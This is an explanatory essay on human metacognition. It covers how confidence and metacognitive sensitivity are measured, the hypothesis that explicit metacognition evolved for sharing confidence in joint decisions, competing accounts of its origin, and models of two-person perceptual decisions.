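# Did explicit metacognition evolve for sharing confidence and deciding together?

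## What metacognition and confidence are and how they are measured

Metacognition is representing, monitoring or controlling one's own cognitive processes, such as perception, memory and decision-making. A student uses it when she works out which lecture she needs to review, and a witness uses it when she tells the police she is fairly sure of the number plate. The psychologist John Flavell named the subject in the 1970s, though experimenters had been asking people how confident they were since the nineteenth century.

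People can put some of this self-knowledge into words, and it is not obvious why they can. Shea, Boldt and colleagues proposed in *Supra-personal cognitive control and metacognition* (2014) that the reportable kind exists to let several people coordinate. Any test of that idea depends on what counts as metacognition and how it is measured.

A man promises on Monday to ring his sister on Thursday. He suspects that he will forget, so he sets a reminder. Reminders are the first example that Friedemann, Bang and Yeung give in *Cognitive Neuroscience of Metacognition*, and this one shows both parts of an influential model by Nelson and Narens (1990). The man estimates how well his memory will perform, which is monitoring, and then acts on that estimate, which is control.

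Shea and colleagues reserve the word "metacognition" for control that uses a representation of some property of a cognitive process. Someone who picks the larger of two rewards is controlling his behaviour, but this does not qualify because he needs only information about the rewards. Their example of metacognition is a population of neurons whose average firing rate represents the length of a line. The spread of firing rates across the population carries information about how reliable that estimate is. If the brain uses the spread to determine how much weight to give the estimate, that is metacognition, even though the person is not aware of the spread.

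### Implicit and explicit metacognition

A skilled typist who hits a wrong key is fractionally slower on the next keystroke, and she may also notice the mistake and say so. Heyes, Bang and colleagues (2020), in *Knowing Ourselves Together*, use these two responses to distinguish implicit from explicit metacognition. The slowing is implicit because it uses information about the typist's own processing automatically and without report. The report is explicit because she consciously represents her error in working memory, the limited store that people use for deliberate thought, and can tell someone about it. A heavy mental load interferes with explicit metacognition but hardly disturbs the implicit form. Shea and colleagues call the two forms system 1 and system 2 metacognition. A vague feeling that a sentence was easy to read is conscious, but Heyes and colleagues still classify it as implicit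 if its effects are automatic and bypass working memory.

Logan and Crump separated the two forms by altering what typists saw on the screen. They inserted errors into correctly typed words and silently corrected errors the typists had made. According to the summary in *Typing Style and the Use of Different Sources of Information during Typing*, the typists' reports matched the screen. They took responsibility for the inserted errors and missed the corrected ones, but their fingers slowed only after errors they had really made.

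Later work suggests that people sometimes fail to report even errors they have corrected. In *Correction Without Consciousness in Complex Tasks*, Pinet and Nozari (2022) collected nearly 15,000 errors from people who typed dictated words and then said whether they had made a mistake. In the first study, typists reported no error on 19% of the trials in which they had pressed backspace. In the second, the figure was about 10%. Unreported repairs were not more common in the middle of a word, as they should have been if typists had forgotten them, since people remember beginnings and ends best. But in the second study, typists also reported corrections on 825 trials in which they had not pressed backspace. Because their reports erred in both directions, some of the "unconscious" repairs may have been conscious ones that they reported carelessly.

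### How a person could compute confidence

In this literature, confidence is an estimate of the probability that one's own decision is correct. Fleming and Daw (2017), in *Self-Evaluation of Decision-Making*, describe several ways a mind could form this estimate.

Suppose a person watches dots drift across a screen and has to say whether they move left or right. Her visual system produces a noisy signal *x*, centred on +1 when the dots move right and on −1 when they move left. She answers "right" if *x* is above zero and "left" otherwise. In a first-order model, her confidence comes from that same signal and nothing else. If the two directions are equally likely and the noise has variance σ², Bayes' rule gives

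confidence = 1 / (1 + e^(−2|*x*|/σ²)).

With σ = 1, a signal of 0.05 yields a confidence of about 52%, and a signal of 2 yields about 98%.

In this model, confidence can never fall below 50%, because if the signal had favoured the other answer, the person would have given that answer. Yet people often know at once that they have pressed the wrong button. One way to explain this is to let evidence keep arriving after the response, so that the total can turn against the choice. Fleming and Daw prefer a more general solution, a second-order model in which the confidence judgement uses a separate signal, correlated with the first but not identical to it. The person combines this signal with the action she has just taken and her beliefs about how reliable both signals are, and infers how likely it is that the action was right. She would do the same calculation to judge somebody else's answer after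 seeing the same screen.

Fleming and Daw's model implies that people's own actions are evidence about whether they are right. In one simulation, the second signal was neutral, but confidence was still near 70% because the simulated person's actions were usually correct. The model also predicts that people should tell their right answers from their wrong ones better when they rate confidence after responding than before. Siedlecka and colleagues found this in an experiment with anagrams. The two experiments in *Action information contributes to metacognitive decision-making* also support this prediction, although the drop in overall confidence that the model predicts appeared in only one of them. Fleming and Daw do not claim that every confidence report works like this. It is well known that confidence rises with the strength of the stimulus when people are right and falls with it when they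 are wrong, but this pattern fits all the models, so it can't be used to choose between them.

Cues from outside the decision can also mislead people about how confident to be. Heyes and colleagues describe an eyewitness experiment in which people tried to recognise faces they had seen earlier. Brighter photographs at the test made them less accurate but more confident, presumably because bright faces are easier to process and people mistake that ease for familiarity.

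### Ratings, wagers and opting out

Most of the human evidence comes from ratings. A participant answers a question and then reports their confidence as a percentage or on a scale such as 1 to 4. Some experimenters instead ask participants in advance whether they will remember a word tomorrow, or whether they would recognise an answer if they saw it.

In post-decision wagering, the participant bets on the answer just given, and the experimenter treats a larger bet as a sign of higher confidence. In opt-out tasks, the participant may skip a question in exchange for a smaller but guaranteed reward. Neither method needs language, so experimenters can adapt them for animals. But the results are somewhat ambiguous, because a cautious person bets little even when sure, and an internal signal of uncertainty could trigger skipping automatically, without explicit metacognition.

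### Calibration

Friedemann and colleagues give an invented set of forty answers, each with a stated confidence. The last column here is calculated from the two before it.

| Stated confidence | Correct | Wrong | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–19% | 0 | 6 | 0% |
| 20–39% | 4 | 3 | 57% |
| 40–59% | 6 | 2 | 75% |
| 60–79% | 6 | 2 | 75% |
| 80–100% | 11 | 0 | 100% |

Calibration is how closely a person's stated confidence matches the share of answers given with that confidence that are correct. A calibration curve plots the last column against the average confidence in each band. A perfectly calibrated person's curve runs along the diagonal. This person's curve lies well above it in the second and third bands, so they are underconfident there. Real people are more often overconfident, as Fleming and Lau note in *How to measure metacognition* (2014).

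A forecaster can be perfectly calibrated without being able to tell rainy days from dry ones. In a town where it rains on 30% of days, a forecaster who gives a 30% chance of rain every morning is perfectly calibrated, but his forecasts don't help people decide which days to carry an umbrella.

### Metacognitive sensitivity

The forecaster lacks the ability to tell one day from another. The corresponding ability in metacognition is metacognitive sensitivity, which is how well a person's confidence separates her correct answers from her errors. A common measure is the area under the type 2 receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, a term from signal detection theory. "Type 2" means that the person is judging her own answers rather than the outside world.

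The forty answers are enough to build such a curve. If "high confidence" means at least 80%, it covers 11 of the 27 correct answers (41%) and none of the 13 wrong ones. With a threshold of 60%, it covers 63% of the correct answers and 15% of the wrong ones. At 40% the figures are 85% and 31%, and at 20% they are 100% and 54%. Each threshold gives one point on the curve, with the percentage of correct answers on the vertical axis and the percentage of wrong answers on the horizontal. The area under the curve is 0.87. This is the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. A value of 0.5 means that confidence carries no information about correctness, and 1 means that it separates correct and wrong answers perfectly.

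Adding ten points to every confidence rating shifts the calibration curve but doesn't change the area under the type 2 ROC curve. Fleming and Lau imagine a woman who gets 60% of general-knowledge questions right, and who says "90%" whenever she is right and "80%" whenever she is wrong. She is badly overconfident, but a listener who knew her habits could identify all her errors.

The Brier score reflects both properties. It is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 for correct, 0 for wrong), so lower is better. Fleming and Lau write it as *O* + *C* − *R*. *O* depends only on how often the person is right, *C* is the calibration error, and *R*, or resolution, measures how much the proportion of correct answers varies across confidence levels.

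The area under the curve also has a weakness, because it grows when the task gets easier. Someone who is guessing cannot know which guesses were right, however good her introspection. Researchers deal with this using *d′*, the standard measure of how well a person tells two stimuli apart, in units of the noise in her perception. An ideal observer with a given *d′*, who lost no information between decision and confidence, would produce one particular type 2 ROC curve. Researchers can therefore calculate the *d′* that an ideal observer would need to match the curve from a real person's ratings. This value is called meta-*d′*, and dividing it by the person's actual *d′* gives her metacognitive efficiency. A ratio of 0.7 means that 30% of the evidence behind the decision failed to reach the confidence judgement. Ratios above 1 also occur, and Fleming and Daw explain them by evidence that reaches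 the confidence judgement but came too late for the decision, or never fed into it.

All of these measures have flaws. In *A comprehensive assessment of current methods for measuring metacognition*, Rahnev (2025) tested 17 of them on existing data sets. All 17 fell when he deliberately corrupted a few per cent of the ratings, as a valid measure should. But the area under the curve and meta-*d′* both rose steeply on easier tasks, while the ratio of meta-*d′* to *d′* fell slightly. Low reliability was a more serious problem. When seventy people took the same test on six days, the reliability of the ratio from one day to another was only 0.42, even with 400 trials a day. A single session is therefore a poor basis for calling someone a good or bad judge of themselves, which matters for every study that compares individuals.

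### What a pair needs from its members' confidence

Suppose two people answer two-choice questions together. Each is right 70% of the time, their errors are independent, and each always reports 70% confidence, so both are perfectly calibrated. They agree and are right on 49% of questions, agree and are wrong on 9%, and disagree on 42%. Because they always report the same confidence, it can't help them choose when they disagree, so they flip a coin and are right half the time. Together they are right on 49 + 21 = 70% of questions, the same as either person alone.

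Now let each of them be 90% sure on half of the questions and 50% sure on the other half, with one person's good questions falling independently of the other's. Each is still right 70% of the time, and each is still perfectly calibrated. This time the pair follows whoever is surer. On a quarter of the questions both are guessing, and the pair gets half of those right. On the other three quarters at least one member is 90% sure, and the pair is right nine times in ten:

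0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.80.

The ten extra points come entirely from sensitivity, meaning that confidence varies from trial to trial with the chance of being right. Each member's area under the type 2 ROC curve rises from 0.5 to 0.74, and the Brier score improves from 0.21 to 0.17, entirely through resolution. The gain also depends on the members' independence. If both were sure on the same half of the questions and unsure on the other half, following the surer one would leave the pair at 70%.

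Metacognitive sensitivity seems to help people receiving advice too. In *Adaptive yet suboptimal integration of advice in decision-making*, people with higher sensitivity came closer to making the best possible use of another person's advice, and the link held when the analysis included their accuracy. This correlation does not establish that sensitivity caused the better use of advice.

Calibration still matters, because the pair has to compare one person's numbers with another's. If one member inflates her confidence, saying "99%" when she should say 90% and "95%" when she should say 50%, her own sensitivity is unchanged. But she now sounds surer than her partner on every question, so the pair always follows her and its accuracy falls back to 70%. If both inflated in the same way, the pair would stay at 80%. *Information-Theoretic Measures of Metacognition* likewise measures how well an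 individual's ratings separate more certain answers from less certain ones without assuming calibration, but its bounds on what a group can achieve require that assumption.

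## The claim that explicit metacognition exists for coordinating several people

Two people deciding together can benefit from each other's confidence only if each can find out how sure the other is. Someone deciding alone also has to give good evidence more weight than bad, but her brain can do much of this without her being aware of it. Shea and colleagues base their coordination hypothesis on this difference.

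### From one head to two

Implicit metacognition already does a lot to regulate one person's behavior. Besides the typists who slow down after errors they miss, Shea and colleagues cite a neurological patient who adjusted to the difficulty of a task although she did not consciously feel effort. They think ordinary learning from experience is enough to produce this kind of control. A man who crosses a dark hallway every night learns, without thinking about it, to rely on his hands more than his eyes. Many other animals seem to control their behavior in the same way. So it is puzzling that people also have explicit metacognition.

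A helmsman and a lookout are in a small boat in fog, looking for a gap in the rocks. The helmsman's brain can learn to use any signal about reliability that arises within it, but it has no direct access to the signals in the lookout's brain. People can do some things together without this information, as when rowers keep time by watching each other move. But if the helmsman and the lookout disagree about where the gap is, they should follow whoever has the clearer view, and to do that they have to compare how clear their views are.

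Shea and colleagues propose that explicit metacognition makes this comparison possible by selecting some of the signals about reliability and putting them in a form that a person can report. The two people can then decide using information from both of them. Shea and colleagues call this supra-personal cognitive control, meaning the control of cognitive processes in two or more people engaged in one task.

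They distinguish their idea from the older one that metacognition exists for mentalising (also called mindreading), which means working out what other people perceive, believe or want. In their own caricature, the older idea is that metacognition lets one hunter infer that another has seen a rabbit. On their account, it lets the hunter who has seen the rabbit tell the other that he has reliable information about where it is.

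This argument is weak where it assumes that one person's automatic processes cannot detect another's signals. Heyes and colleagues note that people unintentionally show confidence in their posture, speed of movement and tone of voice, and that others interpret these signs automatically. The helmsman may slow down because the lookout sounds doubtful, even if neither has thought about confidence. Shea and colleagues claim only that coordination will typically work better when people share metacognitive information, so these unintended signs do not refute them. But the case for *explicit* metacognition then depends on how much a deliberate report adds to what a partner can pick up without it.

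### The work of reporting, interpreting and inferring

Shea and colleagues say explicit metacognition has three functions. One is to make signals available for report, as when the lookout says "I can barely see it". Another is to work out how to respond to them. The pair might look again or start over, or the helmsman might give the lookout's opinion less weight. None of these responses follows from the words alone, so somebody has to know what a weak signal implies for the task.

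The remaining job is to infer reliability when there is no single signal to report. Shea and colleagues suppose that people have fairly direct access to their confidence in what they have just seen. But a student who predicts how easily she will learn a list of words has to judge from clues, such as how smoothly she reads the words. This leaves more room for error, because she may misunderstand what a clue means. Some clues come from prediction errors, the differences between what a brain process predicted and what happened. Large errors may produce a feeling that something was hard to see or do, and a person can learn what that feeling usually means.

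Working memory is limited, so a person can handle only a few such signals at a time, and people under mental load seem to fall back on a single summary. When Bahrami and colleagues had two people judge faint images together, that summary behaved like the strength of the perceived signal divided by its noise. Nobody knows whether the participants could have reported the strength and the noise separately.

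Reports can also shape what people do later. Someone asked to name as many animals as possible soon runs out, and another person can teach her to try farm animals next, then pets. Shea and colleagues count this as supra-personal control spread over time, because one person's advice changes how another responds when her memory fails. The advice can work even if neither of them understands the underlying process. Similarly, people are very wrong about what information guides them when they catch a ball, but they can still tell a teammate how sure they are of catching it.

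### How much the hypothesis claims

The most modest claim is that explicit metacognition contributes to successful coordination between two or more people, which few psychologists would dispute. Shea and colleagues also suggest that explicit metacognition *evolved* to make more complex cooperation possible. In this version, early humans may already have had system 2 (slow, serial thinking that relies on working memory), and perhaps language, when they evolved the ability to bring information about their own processing into system 2. Shea and colleagues also raise, but don't defend, the far more radical possibility that all of system 2 evolved to select and broadcast such information.

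Shea and colleagues hold that explicit metacognition was selected for working together, and that its use in managing oneself came second, as a side effect, even though they agree that this is its most obvious use in everyday life. They argue mainly from a comparison between species. Humans coordinate far more than even their closest primate relatives, and if explicit metacognition arose under pressure for that kind of coordination, other animals should not have it. They acknowledge that they do not have the scope to assess the evolutionary claim properly, and that the evidence for their hypothesis is limited.

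Two years earlier, Frith (2012), in *The role of metacognition in human social interactions*, had proposed that the major, and perhaps only, function of explicit metacognition is to improve social interaction. He starts from evidence that people are bad at introspection. In an experiment by Hall and colleagues, people chose between two jams, then tasted their choice again and explained it. Sometimes the experimenters secretly gave them the jam they had rejected. People missed more than half of these switches and justified a choice they had not made. Frith takes this to suggest that explicit metacognition is valuable because people are willing to give reasons, true or not. Other people can then question those reasons and, over time, improve them.

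The jam experiment is weaker evidence for the hypothesis than it first appears. It concerns people's reasons for a preference and does not show that they misjudge how likely they are to have seen something correctly, which is what the lookout has to report. It is also unclear how a false report would help a partner. Frith would reply that discussion corrects people's accounts of themselves. But then accuracy is a result of social life, and it remains unclear what explicit metacognition was good for before anyone had corrected it.

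Frith connects explicit metacognition not only with pooling confidence but also with the sense of being responsible for one's actions, which helps groups to punish cheats and spare the innocent. In a money-sharing game run by Singer and colleagues, players punished those who had freely chosen to be unfair but not those who had followed written instructions. This social function favours a different skill from pooling confidence. Someone who wants to avoid blame needs a persuasive account of what they did, and an accurate one may hurt them. If explicit metacognition evolved for this purpose, we would expect people to be good at making excuses, but not necessarily well calibrated.

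Frith accepts that much joint action needs no explicit metacognition. Sebanz and colleagues had people press a left button for red and a right button for green. Each stimulus also pointed left or right, which was irrelevant to the task, but people were slower when that direction conflicted with the correct button. This slowing disappeared when a person responded only to red, and returned when a second person joined in and responded to green. The first person's task had not changed, but she now automatically represented her partner's part as well. Honeybees even reach joint decisions about nest sites that are better than an individual's.

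Frith answers that bees can share information only about a few fixed problems, whereas people who face a new task together quickly invent ways to describe how well they saw something. He also believes that the ability to share experiences came before language, though he has no direct evidence for this. Shea and colleagues take no position on which came first.

### Four predictions

Shea and colleagues limit their predictions to tasks that are new to the partners, because practised partners may coordinate automatically. Preventing two partners from talking about how sure they are should harm their joint performance in a way that preventing them from talking about the task itself does not. A mental load, such as remembering a string of digits, should also harm their performance by making the confidence they communicate less accurate or less varied. People who score higher on tests of general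 intelligence should do better, because such scores are associated with effective use of system 2.

Confirming these predictions could establish that explicit metacognition helps people coordinate, but not that it evolved for that purpose, because someone who thinks it evolved for self-control would expect the same results. Any process that depends on working memory should work less well under load. A correlation with intelligence would be even weaker evidence, since intelligence tests predict performance on many demanding tasks.

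The prediction about animals bears more directly on the evolutionary claim. In post-decision wagering, an experimenter first trains an animal to bet high after choices that were probably right, which it might learn with implicit metacognition alone. The experimenter then reverses the rule, so that the animal does better by betting high after choices that were probably wrong. Shea and colleagues argue that an animal with explicit metacognition should be able to learn the new rule, because it could reinterpret its confidence signal. They expect animals without explicit metacognition to fail.

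An animal might pass this test without explicit metacognition by slowly learning the reversed rule through trial and error, just as it could learn that a light no longer signals food. A few quick reversals, or immediate transfer to a different task, would be better evidence of explicit metacognition than success after thousands of trials.

Shea and colleagues leave open whether selection for explicit metacognition was genetic, cultural or both. To the extent that it was genetic, explicit metacognition should vary little between cultures, especially when adults teach children or people act together, and should appear early in life and without instruction. Large cultural differences and a dependence on teaching would point to cultural selection.

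Neither pattern would be decisive. People everywhere might learn the same skill because they face the same problem. Cultural differences in how confident people sound might reflect politeness rather than differences in metacognitive sensitivity, so a useful comparison has to measure both expressed confidence and sensitivity.

### Metacognition for managing oneself

Metacognition can help a person who is acting alone. The first example of metacognition in *Comparing self- and hetero-metacognition in the absence of verbal communication* is a student who decides that she has not mastered a chapter and keeps studying. In *Metacognition in human decision-making*, Yeung and Summerfield (2012) write that people who can recognise their mistakes and judge how sure to be are less likely to repeat the mistakes, or to spend too much time and too many resources on decisions that rest on unreliable evidence.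 Heyes and colleagues add that metacognition helps people notice when their attention has lapsed. People who overestimate their knowledge of information security also take more risks online.

Shea and colleagues would say that implicit learning can handle control within one person. But such learning needs repetition, and some of the most important decisions come up only once. The student cannot take her final exam enough times to learn what her feeling of uncertainty predicts. If she can think about the feeling, she can use it in a plan she has never tried, such as borrowing a different textbook. Frith, like Shea and colleagues, claims that explicit metacognition gives groups this advantage in new situations, but a person can also have it alone.

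Shea and Frith, two of the six researchers who proposed the coordination hypothesis, later discussed the theory that conscious information enters a form of working memory, the global workspace, where many specialised processes can use it. In *The Global Workspace Needs Metacognition* (2019), they argue that the workspace can function successfully only if the information in it includes a metacognitive component.

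An indication of reliability would also help a person deciding alone. Someone trying to remember where she parked may have a vague memory of one street and a clear view of a similar car in another, and she has to decide which to trust. A helmsman and a lookout face the same problem when their information conflicts. If the brain already had to solve this problem within one person, coordination with others may not have been needed to make confidence conscious. The argument still has a gap, because a conscious memory could come with a mark of its reliability that the person can't think about or report separately.

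Brain anatomy does not favour the social account either. Frith notes that the frontmost part of the prefrontal cortex is active in metacognitive tasks and may have enlarged and changed its connections more than any other region during human evolution. That would fit a uniquely human ability. But the region is also active when people remember to do something later or switch between tasks, both of which people do alone.

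Many real cases combine the two uses. In another example from *Comparing self- and hetero-metacognition in the absence of verbal communication*, someone feels ill, doubts that she can diagnose herself, and goes to see a doctor. She uses her doubt to control her own behaviour, and then shares it with the doctor. Evolution could have favoured such a person for either reason or both.

### Mindreading turned on oneself

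In *How we know our own minds*, the philosopher Peter Carruthers (2009) argues that people know their own beliefs and wishes by using on themselves the same ability they use to read other people's minds. He denies that they have any special access to these attitudes. On his view, a man who says he wants to leave the party has interpreted his own behaviour, thoughts and feelings much as he would interpret a friend's. The man doesn't notice because the interpretation is fast and unconscious.

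Much of Carruthers's evidence is that people confabulate, meaning that they sincerely give false accounts of their own attitudes. The people who defended the wrong jam, for example, should have noticed that it was not the one they preferred if they had looked inward and found a preference. If they were interpreting themselves, they would plausibly have assumed it was the jam they had chosen and found reasons for it. Fleming and Daw's second-order model of confidence has a similar structure, since it uses the same calculation to judge one's own answer and somebody else's.

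Carruthers's account is less opposed to the coordination hypothesis than it first seems. He accepts that people can introspect perceptual events such as sights and mental images, and Shea and colleagues suppose that people have direct access to their perceptual confidence. In other cases Shea and colleagues, like Carruthers, think that people often infer how reliable they are from indirect clues. They disagree about which ability came first. Carruthers holds that people could read other minds before they could read their own. Shea and colleagues hold that explicit metacognition concerns one's own processes in the first instance, and that it matters because people communicate what they learn about those processes.

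Frith fits neither neatly, because he treats understanding one's own beliefs and understanding other people's as the same ability. He also describes a situation in which judging others has to come first. Two hunters can each go after a stag or a rabbit. A rabbit is a small, safe reward. If both choose the stag, they share a large reward, but a hunter who goes after it alone gets nothing. Before choosing the stag, each has to be confident that the other will choose it too. Telling a partner how well one can see the stag is useful only after both have decided to hunt it.

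The mindreading account can explain why explicit metacognition is so useful in groups without supposing that it evolved for sharing confidence. On this account, people needed to understand one another to cooperate at all, and the ability that evolved for this turned out to work on oneself too. It is harder for the account to explain why people can judge their own perceptions so finely, since an observer who sees only another person's behaviour has much less information.

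### A skill that people learn from one another

Heyes and colleagues ask what made explicit metacognition work well, whatever it is for, and argue that it need not have been genetic evolution. They compare it to reading. No one has genes that evolved for reading. Teachers and designers of literacy programmes turn brain mechanisms that evolved for recognising small objects into a system for recognising words.

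Four of the five authors, Heyes, Bang, Shea and Frith, also worked on the 2014 paper. The new proposal, the cultural origins hypothesis, makes two claims. The first is that people acquire explicit metacognition through cultural learning, in which a learner comes to know something similar to what another person knows, and because that person knows it. The second, cultural selection, is that some ways of monitoring oneself spread because more people copy them, as useful genes spread by reproduction, even if nobody understands why they work. Heyes and colleagues say there is less evidence for cultural selection, partly because nobody has seriously looked for it.

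Heyes and colleagues divide what people have to learn into discrimination, interpretation and broadcasting. Discrimination means telling feelings about one's own thinking apart from one another and from everything else. Fear of a bear differs from uncertainty about having seen one, but people do mix up such feelings. In one experiment, briefly flashing a disgusted face slightly changed people's confidence in an unrelated judgement. Others can help by giving the feelings different names, as when a coach tells a nervous athlete that she is keyed up, not unprepared. Heyes and colleagues suggest that peekaboo teaches babies the difference between certainty and surprise. The baby is certain of the face when it is visible and uncertain when it is covered, but can be surprised both when it appears and when it vanishes.

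Interpretation means learning what a feeling signifies. People usually judge a statement more likely to be true if it is easy to read. But when experimenters made true statements hard to read and false ones easy, participants began to treat ease as a sign of falsehood. Teachers similarly tell children taking reading tests to reread a question that seems very easy, in case it is a trap.

Heyes and colleagues count the experiments as cultural learning because the experimenter passes on information by arranging what participants see. This definition is broad, since a participant who works out from feedback that easy statements tend to be false might have learned the pattern equally well if no one had put it there. The children in the classroom are a clearer case of cultural learning, because they would probably not discover the advice by themselves.

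Broadcasting means expressing confidence so that others understand it. People have to agree that "certain" is stronger than "sure", and on roughly what probability each word implies. Otherwise they have the same problem as a pair in which one member inflates her ratings. These conventions also complicate research, because when women report less confidence than men in a survey, the two groups may differ in how they express confidence rather than in how sure they feel.

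This hypothesis is compatible with the idea that explicit metacognition is for coordination. Heyes and colleagues cite its benefits to groups as a reason to expect cultural selection. If a woman's decisions depend partly on her brother's judgement, she gains when he learns to judge himself well, so she has a reason to teach him. But a method of self-monitoring could also spread because it helps each person who learns it to pass exams, and Heyes and colleagues list uses for the individual as well as for the group. Showing that people learn explicit metacognition from one another would therefore not show what made it worth learning.

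### From usefulness to origin

Reading also shows why present usefulness is poor evidence of origin. It lets millions of people coordinate, but the brain mechanisms it depends on evolved for something else. To show that explicit metacognition evolved for coordination, one would need evidence that people who had more of it left more descendants, or were imitated more, *because* they coordinated better. Showing that pairs do well when they share confidence gives only a possible reason why it evolved.

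People's ability to report their confidence is also weak evidence about why explicit metacognition evolved, because they can report almost anything they hold in working memory, including the colour of a door. If information about reliability first became conscious because it helped individuals to plan, people with language could have reported it from the beginning without any selection for reporting. If it first became conscious so that people could share it, they could have used it to manage themselves straight away. Since either use would have made the other possible, we can't infer much from the presence of both today about which came first.

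Another problem for the coordination account is explaining how people began to report their confidence. The first person able to say how sure he was would have gained little if no one else knew how to use the information, whereas someone who could judge her own memory would have benefited at once. The best reply is probably that people could already hear doubt in one another's voices, so they would have been ready to use explicit reports of it. People might also have learned to make and interpret such reports at the same time, which is easier to imagine if the ability spread by culture.

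The argument of Shea and colleagues relies heavily on comparing one unusual species, humans, with all other animals. Humans cooperate to an unusual extent, but they also teach, talk and plan for the distant future, and any of these could have created a need for explicit self-knowledge. Frith himself mentions flexible planning as another candidate for what is unique about human metacognition.

Some findings would still separate the accounts. If a largely solitary species quickly mastered reversed wagers, the claim that explicit metacognition arose from human cooperation would be hard to maintain, and the case for self-control would be much stronger. Failure would be less informative, because Heyes and colleagues would expect animals to fail for lack of language and teaching, and Carruthers's account implies the same for any species that cannot read minds.

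Carruthers's account would be hard to defend if some people could not work out what others believe but knew their own beliefs as well as anyone else. Researchers have proposed autism as an example, and Carruthers discusses the claim at length. To count against him, such people would have to be good at judging their own beliefs and wishes. Accurate reports of what they had just seen would not be enough, because he already accepts that people can know what they perceive by introspection.

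Heyes and colleagues suggest a two-stage experiment to test the cultural account. Researchers would first train people to judge their own accuracy in a visual task, then have each of them work with an untrained partner on a memory task. If the untrained partners' metacognitive sensitivity improved, they would have learned a mental skill, since the change of task would leave them little outward behaviour to copy. Heyes and colleagues also predict that people with high metacognitive sensitivity will be better at teaching it. This prediction bears most directly on cultural selection, because good variants can spread only if the people who have them pass them on more effectively.

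The most direct evidence that explicit metacognition evolved for sharing confidence would be a feature that makes sense for communication but not for private use. Shea and colleagues ask whether people represent confidence in a special format that lets them compare it with other people's. Finding such a common scale would be suggestive, but a person alone could also use one to compare how far to trust her memory with how far to trust her eyes. Stronger evidence would be that conscious confidence leaves out information that would help a person acting alone and keeps what a partner needs.

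## Experiments in which two people make a visual decision together

When a helmsman and a lookout disagree about where the gap in the rocks is, they could tell each other only which way they would steer, also say how sure they are, or describe what they saw and how good their eyesight is. In *Optimally interacting minds*, Bahrami, Olsen and colleagues (2010) calculated how well a pair should perform with each kind of message, then compared the predictions with how real pairs did when looking for a faint target on a screen.

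### One faint target and two observers

Two people sat at right angles to each other in a dark room, each with a screen. Six striped patches appeared in a ring for 85 milliseconds, and a second later six more appeared. One patch, in either the first or the second display, had slightly higher contrast than the rest. Each person privately pressed a button to say which display it was in. If they agreed, that was the pair's answer. If they disagreed, they had to settle on a joint answer, which according to *Joint perceptual decision-making* they could discuss freely for as long as they liked. In all but one of the experiments, they then learned which answer was right.

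Let *c* be the extra contrast of the target, positive if the target is in the second display and negative if it is in the first. The observer perceives *x*, which is *c* plus random noise with standard deviation σ, and answers "second" if *x* is above zero. The probability of that answer is Φ(*c*/σ), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. If the target has 3.5 percentage points more contrast than the other patches, an observer with σ = 5 is right about 76% of the time, and one with σ = 10 about 64%.

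This curve is the observer's psychometric function. Someone who never made a mistake would have a curve that jumped from 0 to 1 at zero, and a noisier observer has a flatter one. Bahrami and colleagues therefore measured sensitivity by the slope of the curve at its steepest point:

s = 1 / (σ√(2π)).

The slope *s* measures sensitivity to the target, not metacognitive sensitivity, and it doubles when the noise halves. The pair's joint answers also give a curve with a slope. The collective benefit is that slope divided by the better member's slope, so a value above 1 means that the pair was more sensitive to the target than either member.

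### What each kind of message should achieve

If two people know only each other's choices and toss a coin when they disagree, the pair's curve is the average of their two curves. Its slope is (s₁ + s₂)/2, which is never higher than the better member's slope. They could do better by learning from feedback which of them is more accurate and always following that person, which would give a slope equal to the larger of s₁ and s₂.

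Bahrami and colleagues added their own model, weighted confidence sharing. Each person communicates *z* = *x*/σ, the perceived signal divided by its noise, and the pair chooses according to the sign of z₁ + z₂. When the two disagree, they follow the surer one. They don't have to state numbers. Migdał, Raczaszek-Leonardi and colleagues (2011), in *Information-sharing and aggregation models for interacting minds*, suggest that everyday remarks about leaning one way or being almost sure could serve as rough values of *z*.

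The pair's predicted slope follows from adding two noisy quantities, z₁ and z₂. On a trial with contrast *c*, their means are *c*/σ₁ and *c*/σ₂, and each has variance 1. If the two people's noise is independent, the sum has mean *c*(1/σ₁ + 1/σ₂) and variance 2. Dividing this mean by the standard deviation, √2, gives the pair's curve. Since *s* is proportional to 1/σ, the pair's slope is (s₁ + s₂)/√2.

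In the last model, direct signal sharing, each person communicates *x* and σ separately. The pair can then weight each signal by its precision and decide by the sign of x₁/σ₁² + x₂/σ₂². This sum has mean *c*(1/σ₁² + 1/σ₂²) and variance 1/σ₁² + 1/σ₂². Dividing the mean by the standard deviation gives a slope of √(s₁² + s₂²).

Direct signal sharing is also the standard model of how one brain combines sight and touch. Sorkin, Hays and West (2001) had already applied it to groups doing a visual detection task. Bahrami, Olsen and colleagues (2012), in *What failure in collective decision-making tells us about metacognition*, report that these groups clearly outperformed their members working alone, though performance rose more slowly with group size than the model predicted. Bahrami and colleagues are uncomfortable with the model's implication that two people can pass information to each other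 as faithfully as two parts of the same brain.

The table gives the predicted slope of a pair whose better member has a slope of 1.

| How the pair decides | Slope of the pair | s₂ = 1 | s₂ = 0.5 | s₂ = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coin flip | (s₁ + s₂)/2 | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.65 |
| Better member decides | max(s₁, s₂) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Weighted confidence sharing | (s₁ + s₂)/√2 | 1.41 | 1.06 | 0.92 |
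| Direct signal sharing | √(s₁² + s₂²) | 1.41 | 1.12 | 1.04 |

The two sharing models predict the same performance for a pair of equally sensitive observers, but their predictions differ more as the observers become less equal. Under direct signal sharing, the pair always does at least slightly better than its better member. Under weighted confidence sharing, the pair's sensitivity relative to its better member is (1 + s₂)/√2, where s₂ is the weaker member's sensitivity as a fraction of the better member's. The pair therefore beats its better member only if s₂ is above √2 − 1, or about 0.41. Below that, the better member should decide alone, even if both report their confidence perfectly.

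### Why a confidence report hides the noise

Suppose Anna has noise of σ = 1 and Ben has noise of σ = 2. Anna's signal favours the first display by 1 unit, and Ben's favours the second by 2 units. Each signal is one standard deviation from zero, so each person is 84% sure, and comparing their confidence gives a tie.

But they should follow Anna. If Ben's signal were correct and the true difference were 2 units in favour of the second display, Anna's signal would be off by three of her standard deviations. If Anna's were correct and the difference were 1 unit in favour of the first, Ben's signal would be off by only one and a half of his. Both are 84% confident, but Ben has a strong signal and poor vision, while Anna has a weak signal and good vision. Their confidence reflects only the ratio of signal to noise, so they can't recover either quantity from it.

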